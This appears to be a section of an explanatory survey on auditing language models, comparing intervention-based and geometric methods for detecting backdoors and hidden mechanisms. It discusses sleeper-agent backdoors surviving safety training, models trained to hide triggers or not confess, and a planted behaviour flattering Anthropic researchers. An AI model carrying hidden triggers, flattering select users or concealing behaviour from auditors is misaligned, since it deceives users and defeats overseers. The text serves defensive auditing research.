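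A causal effect still needs interpreting. Honesty steering changed what the AuditBench targets said, but the confessions were often false. The same successful interchange interventions can also support several incompatible explanations, as in the XOR networks, so an auditor can't determine which algorithm a model uses from them alone.

### Matching the criterion to the decision

An auditor can use different criteria for different purposes. A comparison of mechanisms is useful if it preserves the differences that could change the decision, and which differences those are depends on what the developer plans to do.

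The two small networks blocked at the input and at the output both output zero on every input, so someone who only plans to run them can treat them as the same, but someone who expects users to retrain them can't. The following calculation, which is not a published result, shows why. Suppose a user trains both networks to send x to the second output. In the network blocked at the output, the hidden unit already carries x, so gradient descent starts to raise the second output weight at once. In the network blocked at the input, the input weight and the second output weight are both zero. Changing either one alone doesn't reduce the error, so the gradient is zero and plain gradient descent never changes the weights.

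The LLC can separate these networks, which interchange interventions can't do, but it isn't reliable for every question about retraining. A third network, with all three weights at zero, has the same LLC as the network blocked at the input. A user could train the network blocked at the input to send x to the first output, but gradient descent on the third network wouldn't start for either output. Retraining a copy of the network is a better way for an auditor to find out how easily a behaviour comes back.

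### The same mechanism in testing and deployment

An auditor who compares testing and deployment by intervention needs some deployment inputs and a proposed variable or set of units. The auditor can patch values from deployment inputs into test runs, and from test inputs into deployment runs, then check whether the answers change as expected from the mechanism found in testing. Test inputs alone aren't enough, since networks that followed the Nested and Equal-Count rules agreed on the training strings, and in Pythia-1B the correlation between geometric and ablation rankings fell to 0.16 on natural text.

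Few researchers have tried geometric methods on audit tasks. One attempt that addresses this question is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which studies models with backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, and then gives a response an attacker chose. The task is to decide, for each new input, whether the model's answer comes from its normal mechanism.

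The auditor starts with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the model works normally. As in *The Loss Kernel*, the auditor samples parameters near the trained ones and measures how the losses on different inputs vary together. For a new input, the auditor measures the loss against the model's original answer, and so doesn't need to know the correct one. If this loss has a low correlation with the losses on the trusted inputs, that is a warning.

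Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a defence stops every attack without reducing accuracy, and doing nothing gives 0.5. The geometric method averaged 0.93 and the best existing method 0.83. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For methods that flag individual inputs, including their own, Keenan and colleagues chose the warning threshold that gave the best score, but a real auditor would have to set it without knowing which inputs are bad.

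They also planted backdoors in language models. In one, the trigger was a user biography that implied the user was a software engineer. The geometric method ranked a triggered input above a normal one 98.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the best method based on activations. They trained another model's activations to look alike with and without the trigger. The geometric method still separated the inputs perfectly, while the best activation-based method scored 91.0%.

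The language model results may overstate how well the method recognises mechanisms, because the triggered response was always the same hostile sentence. Low correlations could partly reflect an unusual answer rather than an unusual way of producing it. This is less of a concern for the image results, where a triggered image receives an ordinary label such as "airplane".

The method compares inputs within one model and needs no alignment map or proposed algorithm. But the auditor must have the suspicious input and trusted inputs on which the mechanism, and not just the answer, is normal. Keenan and colleagues describe the method as a complement to cheaper monitors that read activations, because sampling takes far more computation than they do.

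### Removed or only silenced

Safety training can leave an unwanted mechanism in place. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three methods and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behaviour and train against it, could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), security researchers still haven't agreed on a practical defence against backdoors that works at scale.

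An auditor who has an input with the trigger and a copy of the model from before the safety training could patch activations between the old and new models. If inserting the old model's activations into the new one brings back the unwanted response, the new model's later layers can still produce it. Patching from the new model into the old one tests whether the new model's early layers still register the trigger. The network blocked at the output shows why both directions matter. Swapping its hidden unit's value within the network has no effect, but inserting that value into an older copy with intact output weights would restore the output.

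This test assumes that activations mean the same thing in both copies, which is more plausible after light training than after heavy training. If the response doesn't return, the mechanism may be gone, or this assumption may be false.

A geometric test would compare refined LLCs or susceptibilities before and after the safety training. The auditor would have to use data that includes the trigger, the behavioural loss, and a comparison model that never had the mechanism. Without that model, the auditor could tell from a change in the LLC that something had changed, but not whether the mechanism was gone.

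The forum post *When does the local learning coefficient track circuit* describes an attempt to test whether the LLC's curve over training shows circuits forming and disappearing, as some researchers have hoped. It calls the strongest claims for the LLC as a stand-alone tracker "basically a mirage". The measurements on Pythia-1B are a similar reason for caution, because the count of constrained directions hardly followed the ablation effects of components inside the bracket circuit.

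### From one model to another

A developer who has audited one model wants to reuse the findings on the next. The interventional criterion requires matched units in the two models and the same base and source inputs for both. Sun and Toneva's score can be computed without naming an algorithm, but it still requires a list of the components that matter in each model.

Geometric measurements on shared inputs are easier to compare. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet used them to correct a 9-billion-parameter reward model that scored long and elaborately formatted answers too highly. They measured the susceptibility of the model's losses on different parts of a benchmark to each of about 74,500 training pairs, then used the results to reweight the pairs and retrained the model.

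Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on benchmark questions where the wrong answer was longer or more elaborate than the right one, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the right answer was longer or more elaborate. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. Unlike the earlier experiments on induction heads and brackets, this one included a control without geometry, which reweighted the pairs by answer length alone. The control overcorrected the bias and hurt performance on a second benchmark much more, so the susceptibilities contained information that length did not.

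The correction also had a serious side effect. On sensitive questions that deserve an answer, accuracy fell by 44 percentage points when the right answer was the longer or more elaborate one. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed the explanation with an ablation. Tracing a fault to particular training examples is useful in an audit, regardless of what it reveals about the mechanism.

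The weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in related models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, without any new measurements. They worked partially on Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design. This is good evidence that a finding about data can carry over, but weaker evidence that the models share a mechanism, because models could learn different mechanisms for favouring long answers from the same examples. The researchers suggest that the weights reveal something about the data and not just about one model. They also knew which bias they were looking for and had a benchmark that measured it, unlike an auditor searching for an unknown aim.

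AuditBench shows that an auditing tool's success can carry over poorly, even between models with the same planted behaviours. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviours and trained the models not to confess. Such models would be a good test for both criteria, because researchers know the intended behaviour is the same and could check whether the mechanism is too.

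### Mechanisms that no test input triggers

In the small network whose second input x₂ was always zero in training, neither criterion detected the weight on that input. Keenan and colleagues give a reason to expect something similar in large models. If a hidden mechanism used parameter directions to which normal behaviour is sensitive, it would damage that behaviour, and ordinary tests would probably catch it. A mechanism that the tests miss should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, along which the parameters can move without changing the model's normal answers. The loss on normal inputs provides almost no information about such a mechanism. Dead units and duplicated weights also produce flat directions, so finding flat directions doesn't indicate a hidden mechanism.

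Interventions have an advantage here because they can put a network into states that no test input produces. They can also activate paths that would never operate naturally, as in Grant and colleagues' small classifier, where a patch changed the answer by switching on a normally silent unit. An extension of that example shows that a patch can also have a dormant effect. It adds a third possible answer, C, and a context value that pushes the network towards C. With the patch, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the network never answers C while the value is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would think that the patch just produced the answer A.

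Checking every possible context is infeasible, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their natural range. Some shifts are harmless, such as those only in directions that don't affect any later layer.

Grant and colleagues also tried to keep interventions closer to natural activations. While training an alignment map, they penalised patched activations that were far from natural ones with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also produced maps that worked better on classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable way to tell which departures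 from natural activations are harmful.

An auditor who stays close to natural activations may miss dormant behaviour, because it may begin only outside the range that the test inputs cover. An intervention that produces something alarming is therefore worth following up, but the auditor still has to find an input that could produce the same state. The left-out bracket strings were such inputs, but no such input existed for Grant and colleagues' classifier.

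The most promising results on finding such inputs come from AuditBench. One of its planted behaviours is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, and none of the tools that read or change activations helped. Another tool had the target write users' messages, and the target often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Once an auditor has found a trigger, they can use it in both interventions and geometric measurements.
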